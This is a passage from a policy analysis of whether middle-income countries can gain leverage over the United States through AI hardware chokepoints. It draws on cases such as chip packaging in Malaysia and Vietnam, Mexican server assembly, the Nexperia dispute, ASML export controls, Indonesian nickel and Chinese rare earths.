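Almost every account puts Malaysia's share of world chip packaging and testing at 13%. The most recent one to give a source, a 2026 article from the market research firm Industrial Info, credits the Malaysian Investment Development Authority. But The Star's *Time for Malaysia to keep its edge in global chips* used the same number in 2024, so it is probably an old estimate that people keep repeating. It is also unclear what the 13% is a share of. The Austrian export promotion programme go-international describes it as a share of *outsourced* capacity, which would leave out companies that package their own chips, as Intel has done in Penang since 1972.

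None of these figures separates out AI chips. Malaysia's share of accelerator packaging is probably very small, since TSMC dominates advanced packaging and does it mainly in Taiwan. A consortium of Malaysian companies plans to have bumping by 2027 and 2.5D packaging by 2028, according to Business Today's *Advanced Packaging, Malaysia’s Next Semiconductor Battleground* (2026). Foreign firms are further along. The Taiwanese company Chipbond has opened a bumping plant in Penang at a cost of close to $200 million, the industry association SEMI (2026) reported. Malaysian plants also package ordinary processors and power chips, which AI servers need, but so do plants in other countries.

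Malaysia does not expect to become dominant. The national news agency Bernama reported that the government is targeting 14% of the global semiconductor market by 2029. This is a different measure from the packaging share, but it is far below the level that would leave customers without alternatives.

Another problem with stopping exports to put pressure on Washington is that many of the chips go to China. Malaysia exported $13.3 billion of integrated circuits to China in 2023 and $6.8 billion to the United States, according to Fulcrum's *Will Southeast Asian Countries Pass the US’ Heightened Export Controls?* Vietnam's exports were even more skewed towards China, at $6.8 billion compared with $0.6 billion to the United States in 2022. These figures understate US exposure because some of the chips sent to China end up in American companies' products, but a ban would still affect factories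 in China first.

Vietnam's most important plant is Intel's site in Ho Chi Minh City, which *Intel moves Costa Rica production to Vietnam* (Da, 2026) describes as the company's largest assembly and test factory. The plant exported $11.67 billion of goods in 2025, and the industrial park's managers forecast $14.6 billion for 2026. Intel has also transferred its EMIB technology there, making it one of the few plants in any middle-income country equipped for advanced packaging.

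India is much further behind. Micron's plant in Gujarat packages memory chips, and Indian governments agreed to pay 70% of the project's cost to attract it. Tata Electronics is building a packaging plant in Assam and a chip factory in Gujarat. Neither packaging plant gives India a significant share of world packaging yet, but Tata's is unusual because its owner is Indian.

Mexico's position in server assembly is much larger than any of these. Mexico News Daily's *Mexico in Numbers* (2026) cites a study by the bank Banamex that puts Mexico's share of US server imports at 34.5% in the first half of 2026, just behind Taiwan's 36%. In the second quarter it was nearly 40%. Dollar estimates vary widely, probably because they cover different products. S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Picture This* (2026) gives one of the highest, $82.9 billion in Mexican server exports in the first half of the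 year. Over the 12 months to June, 93.9% of Mexico's server exports went to the United States.

Very little of that value is Mexican. Mexico imports more than 95% of the inputs for its computers and other electronics, according to the bank UBS, also cited by Mexico News Daily. A state official in Chihuahua thought 3% to 7% Mexican content per server was a realistic aim under current conditions, compared with 39% for cars. Accelerators and other chips can make up to 95% of the value of a server's contents, and Mexico makes almost none of them.

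### China's ban on Nexperia's exports

Nexperia makes diodes, transistors and other simple chips, largely for cars. It makes the wafers in Hamburg and Manchester, and until the dispute it sent most of them to a plant in Dongguan, near Hong Kong, for packaging. Its parent company, Wingtech, has been on the US Entity List since December 2024. The listing did not affect Nexperia until September 2025, when the United States extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by a listed one (Noah Tan, 2026, *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination*).

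The main events after that were:

- **30 September 2025:** The Dutch economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, which no minister had used since 1952, to gain the power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) accuses the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, of improperly transferring assets, money and technology to a foreign entity.
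- **4 October:** China's commerce ministry prohibited Nexperia's Chinese business and its subcontractors from exporting certain finished components without a licence, S&P Global (2025) reported.
- **Early October:** An Amsterdam court suspended Zhang at the request of other board members and placed all but one of Nexperia's shares with a trustee.
- **1 November:** China announced that it would ease the ban, days after Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a one-year trade truce.
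- **19 November:** The Dutch minister suspended the order. The court's measures stayed in force.

Estimates differ on how much of Nexperia's output China had blocked. Noah Tan puts the share that had to pass through China at more than 70%. The head of Nexperia's Chinese business told Yicai Global, a Chinese business news service, that about 70% of shipments had come from Dongguan alone. According to S&P Global AutoTechInsight, Wingtech's chairman said China had 80% of capacity and Dongguan had 70% of that, which would put Dongguan's share of the total at 56%. Nexperia also had packaging plants in Malaysia and the Philippines, but they were far too small to take over the work immediately.

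Nexperia supplied only 5% of the world's discrete (single-function) chips for cars (Caixin Global, 2025). The price formula above gives a cost increase of 1.3% from losing a supplier of that size if the elasticity is 5, and 11% if it is 1.5. The actual damage was much worse, because a carmaker that has approved one transistor for an airbag cannot simply fit another. The elasticity was probably below 1 for the first few weeks, which is too low for the formula to work.

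Honda expected to build 110,000 fewer vehicles in North America and to lose around ¥150 billion ($969 million), according to Automotive Logistics' *Semiconductor supply chain disruption*. That loss, caused by a shortage of very cheap parts, is about $8,800 per unbuilt vehicle and nearly half of Nexperia's annual revenue. Nissan made much smaller cuts, totalling 2,300 vehicles at one plant in November. LexisNexis reported that Nissan also set aside ¥25 billion for supply risks, partly because of Nexperia.

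The Nexperia chip shortage also affected middle-income countries. Honda stopped a plant in Mexico, and a Brazilian official warned that some manufacturers there might have to halt operations within two to three weeks, according to *China Block on Nexperia Chip Shipments Hobble Global Carmakers*. Honda also kept three plants in China shut until 19 January 2026 because of a chip shortage, which Reuters' *Honda Extends China Plant Closures on Nexperia Chip Shortages* (2026) linked to Nexperia.

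The shortage continued after China eased its ban because Nexperia's Dutch headquarters had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan. By January 2026 several carmakers were getting around this by buying wafers directly from Nexperia's European operations, so the worst of the disruption lasted about three months.

### What China gained from the ban

In November 2025 the Dutch minister suspended the order and the United States postponed its rule on subsidiaries for a year, both of which China wanted. The link between the packaging ban and the Dutch suspension is fairly strong, since the minister cited China's steps to restore chip supplies as a reason for it. The link to the American postponement is much weaker. In the same truce China paused its export controls on rare earths, which American manufacturers needed more urgently than Nexperia's transistors, so the United States might well have postponed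 the rule even without the packaging ban.

China has not regained control of Nexperia for Wingtech. On 11 November 2026 the Amsterdam court allowed its appointed officials to look for investors in Nexperia and ordered Wingtech not to obstruct them, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech says that it could be fined up to €300 million for disobeying, that it will appeal, and that the ruling has no legal effect in China.

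In the meantime each half of Nexperia has been replacing the other. The Dutch side is adding packaging capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and using outside contractors, and it has made Tata a partner. It recorded $1.18 billion in one-off losses for 2025, yet its revenue fell by only about 1% and its market share held steady, as Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) reported. (Three quarters of that year came before the ban, so the revenue figure makes the disruption look milder than it was.)

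The Chinese side began looking for other wafers in late 2025 and started early production with Chinese suppliers in July and August 2026. The unit reached mass production in less than 11 months, according to its top executive, cited in the state-owned *China Daily* (Zhang, 2026, *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban*). Even if that slightly overstates the speed, China's hold over Nexperia's European business and Europe's hold over the Dongguan plant both weakened a great deal within about a year. Industry insiders told Yicai Global that competitors had probably taken some of the Chinese unit's customers.

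AI demand has since made packaging harder to replace. Nexperia's interim chief executive said the company was "totally oversubscribed" in Claims Journal's *Chipmakers Warn AI Demand Is Creating Bottlenecks in Automotive Supply Chain* (2026). The head of STMicroelectronics, another chipmaker, said some packaging firms were abandoning mainstream chips for AI work. A customer that lost a Malaysian or Philippine packager today might therefore wait longer for a replacement than it would have when demand was weaker, even if that plant had never handled an AI chip. Malaysia and the Philippines will have this advantage only until packagers build more capacity, which they are doing, partly in Malaysia.

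A Malaysian government would find it harder to copy China. The Chinese authorities told Nexperia's local staff to ignore their Dutch headquarters, and the company's ultimate owner sided with the authorities. China also had chip factories that could eventually supply the Dongguan plant with wafers. If Malaysia took over a plant that packages Intel processors, Intel could leave it idle by withholding wafers that nobody else could make.

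### How easily companies move plants

In July 2025 Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told employees in *Steps in the Right Direction* (2025) that the company planned to move its Costa Rican assembly and testing to its larger sites in Vietnam and Malaysia. By early May 2026 the managers of the Ho Chi Minh City industrial park had reported that the production lines had arrived. Some were for high-end data-centre processors, so the move was not limited to low-value work. Intel kept its engineering and corporate offices in Costa Rica.

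Intel has pulled out of chip assembly in Costa Rica twice. The Tico Times' *Intel to close Costa Rica chip assembly plant, lay off 1,500 workers* (2014) reported the first plan to close the operation there and move the work to Asia over six months. Intel later resumed assembly in the country and then left again, even though Costa Rica had hosted the company for more than 27 years and the World Bank had just moved the country from the upper-middle to the high-income group.

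The two closures suggest that a company can move packaging in six to ten months if it already owns suitable plants elsewhere and can keep the old one running during the move. A sudden export ban would remove the second condition, and the government could also stop the machines from leaving. Nexperia's customers faced something closer to this situation. But most large chip companies would still have suitable plants elsewhere. Intel can package in both Malaysia and Vietnam, so if one country's government obstructed Intel, it would mostly help the other country.

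Server assembly can also move to other countries. China supplied 60.4% of US purchases of computer equipment in 2017 and 2% in the first half of 2026, according to Banamex. Most of the lost share went to Taiwan and Mexico. Tariffs and political tension drove much of the change, so it is a reasonable guide to what customers do when they come to distrust a supplier's government.

In Mexico, foreign companies, especially Taiwanese ones, do most of this work. Pegatron, a Taiwanese company, has five plants in Ciudad Juárez alone. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia encouraged the Taiwanese manufacturers to build in Mexico, so the companies that a stoppage would hurt also choose where the next factory goes.

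### Where there is leverage, and for how long

The table gives rough estimates of how long buyers would need to adjust if a government stopped exports. They are extrapolated from the Nexperia and Intel cases, since no country has tried this with AI hardware.

| Position | What a ban would hold up | Time for buyers to adjust |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional packaging with several approved plants | Very little | Weeks, if there is spare capacity |
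| Conventional packaging of a certified part at one main plant | Every product that needs the part | About 3 months for a workaround, a year for a full replacement |
| Intel's packaging in Vietnam | Some of Intel's server and laptop processors | 6 to 10 months, perhaps longer in an emergency |
| Server assembly in Mexico | About a third of US server imports | Probably several months |
| Malaysian-owned 2.5D packaging | Nothing before about 2028 | Depends on whether customers come |

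A government that wants to use conventional packaging as leverage would have to look for individual parts that are hard to replace, because national market share is a poor guide. Nexperia caused a crisis with 5% of its market, while most of Malaysia's 13% share of a much larger market may be easy to replace. The government would need to know which components have only one approved plant and how much stock customers keep. Companies guard this information closely, but a ministry could collect some of it through customs records or as a condition of investment grants. Even if it found such a part, withholding it might first hurt carmakers in Japan or Germany, which have no say over American chip controls.

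Mexico currently has the strongest position. Under the price formula, losing a supplier with 34.5% of the market would raise costs by 11% if the elasticity is 5 and by 133% if it is 1.5, although this counts only imports, not servers built in the United States. Six months without exports would hold up $82.9 billion worth of servers but, if 3% to 7% of a server's value is Mexican, would cost Mexico only $2.5 billion to $5.8 billion in local income.

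The expensive parts of servers assembled in Mexico come from Taiwan and elsewhere, and their owners could send new shipments to factories in Taiwan or Texas instead. Mexico could withhold only factory space, workers and a location near the American border. These are valuable while American companies are rushing to build data centres, but Mexico is so exposed to American retaliation that a threat to ban server exports completely would be hard to believe. Slowing customs clearance or power connections would be more plausible, and Mexico could more easily deny that it was deliberate.

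American tariff policy already favours these servers. Waugh (2026), in *Trade in AI-Related Products*, finds that exemptions have shielded much of the AI-related trade from US tariffs, and that Mexico and Taiwan account for about half of that trade. The exemptions show that Washington is reluctant to make servers more expensive, but they are weak evidence of Mexican influence, because they apply to products rather than to countries and American technology companies have their own reasons to want them. The Atlantic Council's *Mexico can turn USMCA pressure into an industrial opportunity* reports that the United States appears to be seeking stricter rules on where goods' components come from in talks on revising the North American trade agreement. Servers currently enter duty-free with hardly any Mexican content, so they could lose that treatment if the new rules covered them.

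Advanced packaging could matter more in the longer run. *Intel reassigns global fabs, eyes early 14A and EMIB-T AI wins* (Chen, 2026) reports that Intel is promoting EMIB-T, a newer version of its packaging technology, to AI customers. A headline from Schilling's *Intel Foundry konkretisiert EMIB-T* mentions expansion in Malaysia. If Intel becomes a serious alternative to TSMC, Vietnam and Malaysia could host a stage of AI chip production that has very few other suppliers. But Intel also does advanced packaging in New Mexico, and it would decide which site got each order.

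The host government has the most influence over such a company just before it installs the equipment. The Hanoi Times (2025) reported that in October 2025 Intel asked the Ho Chi Minh City authorities for help with operating permits and with flying in machinery. Intel has since donated a production line of 13 machines to a local training centre. Before installation, a government could also ask the company to use local suppliers or to support it in Washington on export rules, but asking for too much could lead a company like Intel to send the machines to Penang instead.

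## Refusing to export machines and minerals

A government that stopped exports of packaged chips would mostly send customers to plants in other countries. Refusing to export should work better when there is no other supplier. The best example is the Dutch company ASML, which makes the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. Yet between 2022 and 2024 the Dutch government restricted ASML's sales to China largely because the United States wanted it to. If the Netherlands, a rich country and close American ally, could not use ASML to bargain with Washington, a poorer country with a weaker product probably couldn't either.

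### Two kinds of lithography machine

ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which the most advanced chips require, print circuits using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Each costs $150 million to $400 million, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026). Older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines use 193-nanometre light and a layer of water that sharpens the image. ASML ships about 90% of these, and Nikon of Japan is its only competitor.

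The Dutch government has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, so the later negotiations were about immersion machines. The wavelength of their light is too long to print the smallest features in one pass, but a chipmaker can expose the same layer two to four times to build up a finer pattern. China's largest foundry, SMIC, sold 7-nanometre chips made this way in 2022. The method is slow and wasteful. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that SMIC's next process costs 40% to 50% more than TSMC's equivalent and that as few as a fifth of the chips are usable. But the method lets China make AI accelerators without EUV.

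### How the Netherlands came to restrict ASML

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of 11 types of American chipmaking equipment to China and then asked its allies to do the same. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said the following month that Washington could not simply impose such changes, "because the Americans need us too". President Biden raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, in January 2023. By the end of that month the United States had a deal with the Netherlands and Japan.

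The United States, the Netherlands and Japan never published their deal. According to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, some of the Dutch changes might never become public. Dutch officials could, for example, start refusing a type of licence they had previously considered case by case.

Schreinemacher announced the new Dutch controls on 8 March 2023. They took effect almost six months later, on 1 September, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023). The controls required a licence to export immersion machines with an overlay error of 1.5 nanometres or less. Overlay is how precisely a machine lines up one pattern on top of another, which is critical when it has to print the same layer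 several times. The limit covered ASML's NXT:2000i and newer models.

Even then, ASML kept shipping these machines to China, because the Dutch government gave it licences that ran until January 2024. In October 2023 the United States extended its own controls to less precise machines, with an overlay error of up to 2.4 nanometres, if they were going to advanced chip plants. It used the zero threshold for American content to bring these Dutch-built machines under US law. American officials also complained about the shipments the Dutch had licensed. On 1 January 2024 ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) disclosed that the Dutch government had partly revoked a licence to ship two of the company's newest immersion models.

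In September 2024 the Netherlands adopted the American limit of 2.4 nanometres. Under the exception for countries with matching controls, ASML then had to apply to the Dutch government instead of the US government for licences to ship the NXT:1970i and 1980i. Reuters' *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* (2024) described this as retaking oversight. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) called it a technical change and said the company expected no effect on its finances. The Netherlands had therefore regained the right to decide on applications without loosening the rules.

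That right still had some value. In December 2024 the United States issued new foreign direct product rules for chipmaking equipment. They exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls, but covered equipment made in Malaysia, South Korea and Taiwan.

### What the negotiators said afterwards

Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* uses these negotiations to test whether controlling a chokepoint gives a country leverage. Dylan, a Harvard scholar who previously led policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, interviewed senior former American and Dutch officials who had taken part. The interviews covered whether the Netherlands would have acted as soon without American pressure, what had given it leverage, and why Washington had not used its strongest legal tool earlier. Dylan deliberately chose ASML as a favourable case. If even this company gave its government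 little leverage, owners of weaker chokepoints should expect less.

There were some signs of Dutch leverage. The October 2022 rules hurt American toolmakers before any ally had promised to follow, and a senior Commerce Department official, Alan Estevez, publicly called them a "down payment". The rules also addressed a Dutch complaint that American equipment was helping Chinese firms manage without EUV. Interviewees credited the Dutch with a small group of technically able officials, close cooperation with ASML and personal attention from Rutte. The American rule of October 2023 may even have helped the Dutch government, because Dutch officials could tell China they were being coerced.

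But Dylan found other explanations for most of this. Washington would not have restricted its own companies unless it expected the controls to slow China. The two governments had agreed the timetable for the Dutch controls in advance, so the delay after the deal was not a sign of Dutch resistance. The Dutch revoked the licences for further shipments soon after Washington found out about them.

The United States could have used the foreign direct product rule against ASML from the start. One former official called it a "pistol on the table". When asked why they had waited, American officials mostly talked about the value of alliances and Biden's preference for working with allies. None mentioned a risk of Dutch retaliation. Several thought in hindsight that they should have moved faster.

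This is good evidence that the Dutch never made a threat that Washington took seriously, but weaker evidence that ASML gave them no leverage. Dylan does not say how many people were interviewed, and former officials have reasons to remember their decisions as principled rather than fearful. They may also not have mentioned retaliation because ASML's importance had already shaped what they thought it reasonable to ask for.

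Some American officials also waited because they worried that using the rule would push allies to design American components out of their products. This looks like a form of leverage, because the United States would lose its legal hold over ASML's machines if ASML removed those components. The possibility made Washington more cautious without any Dutch threat. But removing them would take ASML many years, and the United States still acted in October 2023.

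### Whether the delay was a Dutch gain

ASML sold many machines to China while the governments negotiated, and China's share of its immersion machine sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that Chinese companies bought nearly 90 of the 129 immersion machines ASML shipped in 2024, for $5 billion to $7 billion. It blames this on a two-year window before the Dutch controls covered the less precise models. American critics regard the window as a loophole, but the sales were also a large source of income for the Netherlands, where ASML has many of its suppliers.

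The agreed timetable may be a sign of Dutch leverage, although Dylan counts it as evidence against it. A reluctant government would bargain for a slow timetable, and if Washington first asked for an immediate ban and then accepted months of further sales, the Dutch won a concession. The deal is unpublished, so it is hard to know whether this happened.

The size of the gain is also uncertain. Chinese companies were stockpiling, so some of the sales would otherwise have come later. The Dutch government was surprised by how many machines ASML was shipping, and Rutte reportedly reprimanded the company's chief executive in November 2023. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from ASML making the most of its licences rather than from government strategy. The delay probably did benefit the Dutch economy, and Washington seems to have tolerated it more out of regard for the alliance than out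 of fear. Few middle-income countries could count on the same patience, although the Philippines and Thailand are also American treaty allies.

The gain may not last either. In April 2026 members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act, which would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). The servicing ban could hurt Chinese chipmakers quickly, because the machines need specialist maintenance about every six months.

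*Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China, and that the current trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". The Dutch have responded by lobbying Congress and working with the European Commission, and have not threatened American customers. This approach might succeed. *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 2026) reports that one Democratic senator, Ruben Gallego, considers the bill too broad and thinks it could be delayed until next year.

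### Three conditions for leverage

Dylan concludes that a middle power needs to meet three conditions:

1. It controls a chokepoint that the leading power cannot easily replace.
2. Losing access would cost the leading power more than it would cost the middle power.
3. The middle power can withstand retaliation, in the same supply chain or elsewhere, for as long as the dispute requires.

The Netherlands meets the first condition. It probably fails the second, since stopping EUV deliveries would seriously harm the United States but could ruin ASML. It clearly fails the third. ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes the EUV light source in San Diego, and ASML builds the machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. The United States could also retaliate by restricting finance or military protection.

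The second condition is a little too strict, because a government that cares far more than Washington about an issue might accept the larger loss. But the American interviewees found Dutch retaliation hard to imagine.

Owning a chokepoint can even attract pressure. In *The Limits of Leverage*, guywj argues that ASML has brought the Netherlands more pressure, since most decisions about its exports began with American demands. In a Leiden University thesis, van Veen makes the related proposal that a critical company increases a small state's own power but reduces the power it gets from acting with others. This fits the negotiations reasonably well, though the same demands might have been worse for a country with nothing Washington needed.

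ASML's customers are a further problem. Tech Policy Press' *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* points out that the largest is TSMC, so a Dutch ban meant to put pressure on Washington would have to either cut off Taiwan or apply only to American-owned factories. Cutting off Taiwan would antagonise a country that had no part in the dispute, while sparing it would leave TSMC free to keep making Nvidia's chips there.

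### Indonesia's nickel ore

Indonesia banned exports of unprocessed nickel ore in January 2014 for a different reason, which was to get factories built in the country. It partly relaxed the ban in 2017 and restored it in January 2020, two years earlier than planned. Nickel matters little for AI hardware because it goes mainly into stainless steel and batteries, but this is the best-known case of a middle-income country using an export ban to move up a supply chain.

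The ban worked by making ore cheaper inside Indonesia than outside. Suppose a tonne of ore containing 1.7% nickel costs $60 abroad and $30 in Indonesia. Ignoring losses, a smelter needs about 59 tonnes of ore to make a tonne of nickel, so a smelter in Indonesia saves about $1,800 per tonne of nickel. Foreign companies could get that saving only by building smelters there.

Indonesia's exports of processed nickel rose from around $3 billion in 2017 to more than $30 billion in 2022, and its share of world nickel mining grew from about a third in 2019 to about 60% in 2024. The export figures overstate what Indonesia earned, because they include imported equipment and profits that went to foreign owners. C4ADS, a Washington research group, estimated in 2025 that Chinese companies controlled about three quarters of the country's refining capacity.

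After the 2014 ban, Chinese smelters first turned to ore from the Philippines, although much of it was lower grade. By 2020 Chinese companies had already built large plants in Indonesia, and from then on they responded mainly by building more. Some battery makers also switched to nickel-free chemistries, mainly because these were cheaper.

Indonesia's political influence did not grow nearly as fast as its refining. The European Union challenged the export ban at the World Trade Organization and won in November 2022. Indonesia appealed to an appellate body that had no members, so the ruling had no legal force and Indonesia kept its policy. But it failed to get a minerals agreement with Washington that would have helped its nickel qualify for American electric-car subsidies. Some US senators objected to such an agreement, partly because of Chinese ownership in Indonesia's nickel industry.

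In July 2025 the United States announced a trade framework in which Indonesia agreed to remove restrictions on exporting critical minerals to the United States in return for a lower tariff. Indonesian officials said this would not include raw ore. Even so, the United States was using access to its market to weaken Indonesia's export controls, and there is little sign that Indonesia used its nickel to change an American rule.

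A government could do the equivalent for AI hardware by making access to something scarce, such as land with a power connection, conditional on local chip packaging or design. That could bring investment without a confrontation. But unless the government also negotiated over ownership and technology, the country could end up like Indonesia, with a lot of production and little say over it.

### Japan's licences for chip chemicals

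In July 2019 Japan tightened export controls on three materials that South Korean companies needed to make chips and displays: hydrogen fluoride, which cleans and etches silicon; photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used in lithography; and fluorinated polyimide, a film for displays. Earlier that year South Korea had bought about 44% of its imported hydrogen fluoride from Japan and more than 90% of each of the other two. Exporters now needed a licence for each contract, and approval could take up to 90 days. In August Japan also removed South Korea from its list of trusted trading partners.

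Japan's official reason was that South Korea had weak controls over sensitive goods, but most observers thought Japan wanted a policy concession. South Korea's Supreme Court had ordered Japanese companies in late 2018 to compensate Koreans who had done forced labour for them during the Second World War, and Japan wanted the South Korean government to resolve the matter.

Japan slowed its exports of the materials but did not stop them. It began approving photoresist shipments within about five weeks, and the large chipmakers kept their plants running with stocks and other sources. The threat had looked powerful because expensive chips depended on cheap materials, but the chance that the punishment works, $\mu$ in the earlier bargaining formula, was low, so South Korea had little reason to give in.

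Meanwhile, South Korean companies began replacing Japanese suppliers. The government promised about 7.8 trillion won ($6.5 billion) over seven years for research on materials, parts and equipment. Local firms made more hydrogen fluoride, and imports of it from Japan fell by more than four fifths between 2018 and 2020. Photoresists were much harder to replace. Samsung bought some through Belgium, where a Japanese company had a joint venture. The American company DuPont agreed to invest in production in South Korea.

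South Korea also complained to the World Trade Organization and came within hours of ending an agreement to share military intelligence with Japan. The dispute lasted until March 2023, when President Yoon Suk Yeol proposed compensating the victims through a Korean foundation. Japan lifted the controls on the three materials that month and restored South Korea's trusted status in July.

Japan therefore got roughly what it wanted, but nearly four years later and from a new president who had campaigned on better relations. The controls probably contributed little to this outcome. Their clearest lasting effect was that Japanese hydrogen fluoride producers lost much of their largest foreign market. Japan could afford that loss, but a similar one might be very costly for a middle-income country with only one or two specialised exports.

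### China's rare earths

China has used rare earths, metals needed in small quantities for magnets, lasers and chipmaking equipment, to win changes in American chip policy. Neither the Netherlands nor Indonesia managed this with its exports. China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced large tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of them, including dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets work at high temperatures.

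Magnet shortages spread within weeks, and Ford stopped a factory in Chicago for a week in May. Later that month the United States restricted sales of chip design software to China. After talks in London in June, China agreed to speed up rare earth licences, and by early July Washington had lifted the software restrictions. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, also linked the return of Nvidia's H20 chips to the Chinese market to the deal on magnets. The link between rare earths and the software decision is stronger, though lifting those restrictions only returned China to its position in early May. Nvidia had been lobbying hard over the H20, so rare earths were probably only part of the reason for its return.

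China went much further in October 2025, adding five more rare earths and extending its controls to goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does with chips. Some goods were covered if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. Officials would also consider licence applications connected with advanced chips case by case. If the rules had taken full effect, a chipmaker in Taiwan could have needed permission from both Washington and Beijing to fill a single order.

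After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China paused the October measures for a year, and the United States postponed its rule on subsidiaries of listed companies. On 9 November 2026 China extended its pause by only two months, to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It later extended a separate suspension of restrictions on mineral exports to the United States to 27 January, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). China never suspended the licences it introduced in April 2025, so it can still slow some shipments during the truce.

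China got several of the policy concessions it wanted. The October rules also gave it a say by making the United States negotiate over Chinese export rules as well as American ones. But China has not persuaded the United States to lift its main controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.

Substitutes for Chinese rare earths have been slow to arrive. Japan helped finance the Australian company Lynas after China restricted rare earth shipments in 2010. Lynas first produced an oxide of dysprosium, a critical heavy rare earth, about 15 years later, in Malaysia in May 2025, and only on a small scale. Buyers can probably move faster now that governments are paying. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to buy a stake in the American mining company MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price. But separating these metals is difficult, and the equipment often comes from China.

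### Which exporters could bear the consequences

The table applies Dylan's three conditions to all four cases. The answers are rough judgements. The Indonesian row concerns a demand for investment, which is much easier for foreign companies to accept than a change in another government's law.

| Exporter, product and target | Hard to replace? | Would the target lose more? | Could the exporter withstand retaliation? |
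|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands: lithography machines, United States | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Indonesia: nickel ore, foreign smelters | Partly in 2014, more so by 2020 | Yes, for smelters that relied on its ore | Mostly |
| Japan: chip chemicals, South Korea | Photoresists yes, hydrogen fluoride only briefly | Yes, if Japan had stopped exports completely | Mostly |
| China: rare earths, United States | Yes, for several years | Yes | Yes, at a high cost |

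China stands out most on the third condition. It could respond to American tariffs with its own, and it has a huge home market for the metals it doesn't export. None of the other middle-income countries that package chips or assemble servers has anything similar. They might do better as a group, but each would still have to decide whether to risk its own trade with the United States.

Malaysia hosts the Lynas plant and has rare earth deposits of its own. It had banned exports of raw rare earths to encourage processing at home, much as Indonesia did with nickel. But in a trade agreement in October 2025, it promised the United States that it would not ban or set quotas on exports of critical minerals to American buyers. The November 2026 licence rule still covered Malaysia and Indonesia, despite the promises both had made.

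## Building a substitute at home

A country that can't buy a product can try to weaken the seller's refusal by learning to make the product itself, rather than by withholding its own exports. Brazil prepared to copy HIV medicines that it thought cost too much, and won large price cuts. India built a supercomputer in the 1980s and 1990s after long delays in buying American ones. The machine worked, but it probably had little to do with the later loosening of American controls. Today's Indian and Malaysian chip designers face a further problem, because they need foreign foundries and the United States regulates what those foundries may ship.

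### Why a seller might give way

A home-made substitute improves the buyer's outside option, so a refusal hurts less. It also makes refusing less useful to the seller, since the buyer will have the capability anyway. A government that controls exports for security reasons should keep refusing as long as

$$(1-a)\,B > R$$

Here $B$ is the value the government places on denying the buyer a capability completely, $a$ is the share of that capability the buyer can supply for itself, and $R$ is what the seller's side would gain from the sale. If $B$ is 100 and $R$ is 20, refusing makes sense until the buyer can meet 80% of its own needs. If $B$ is 25 and $R$ is still 20, that threshold falls to 20%.

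A company that only wants money is easier to influence than a government. It will usually cut its price to a little below what the substitute would cost, including the trouble of switching. A country with a mediocre substitute can therefore get a discount long before it gets an export licence. The seller's government can also cut off the tools and parts that the substitute depends on.

American export law calls the government's side of this reasoning "foreign availability." The term means that buyers can already get a comparable product from outside the United States, so a control mostly costs American companies sales. Congress wrote the idea into the Export Administration Act of 1979. Under the procedure that grew out of that law, the government is supposed to drop a control if the foreign product is of comparable quality, buyers can actually get it, and there is enough of it to make the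 control ineffective. The president can still keep the control on security grounds.

That procedure is for items on the "national security" part of the control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security controls AI accelerators mainly under regional stability, so a country that wants them would struggle to use the procedure. The section of the regulations on supercomputers, advanced chip production and chipmaking equipment has a weaker version, in which the Bureau promises case-by-case review if a foreign-made item does the same job and does not need a licence under that section. Even this might not help an Indian company whose chips come from TSMC, because the foreign direct product rule can bring those chips under American control too.

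### India's first supercomputers

In the mid-1980s the American company Cray Research made most of the world's fastest computers, which were useful for forecasting the weather and for designing nuclear weapons. India had tested a nuclear device in 1974 and stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. When it asked to buy Crays for weather forecasting and for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, American officials argued for years. The United States eventually sold India a single-processor Cray X-MP for forecasting, with limits on who could use it. The Bangalore sale collapsed in the early 1990s, after delays had made the computer obsolete.

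Indian accounts often say that the United States refused outright to sell India a supercomputer. Down To Earth's *Giga hit or mega flop?* (1998) reports that it refused to sell the Cray Y-MP because the machine could have military uses. UNIDO, the United Nations' industrial development organisation, attributes India's own programme, which began in 1987, mainly to delays in getting an earlier model, the Cray X-MP, and a belief that Indian engineers could build something themselves. Both accounts may be right, since they concern different machines.

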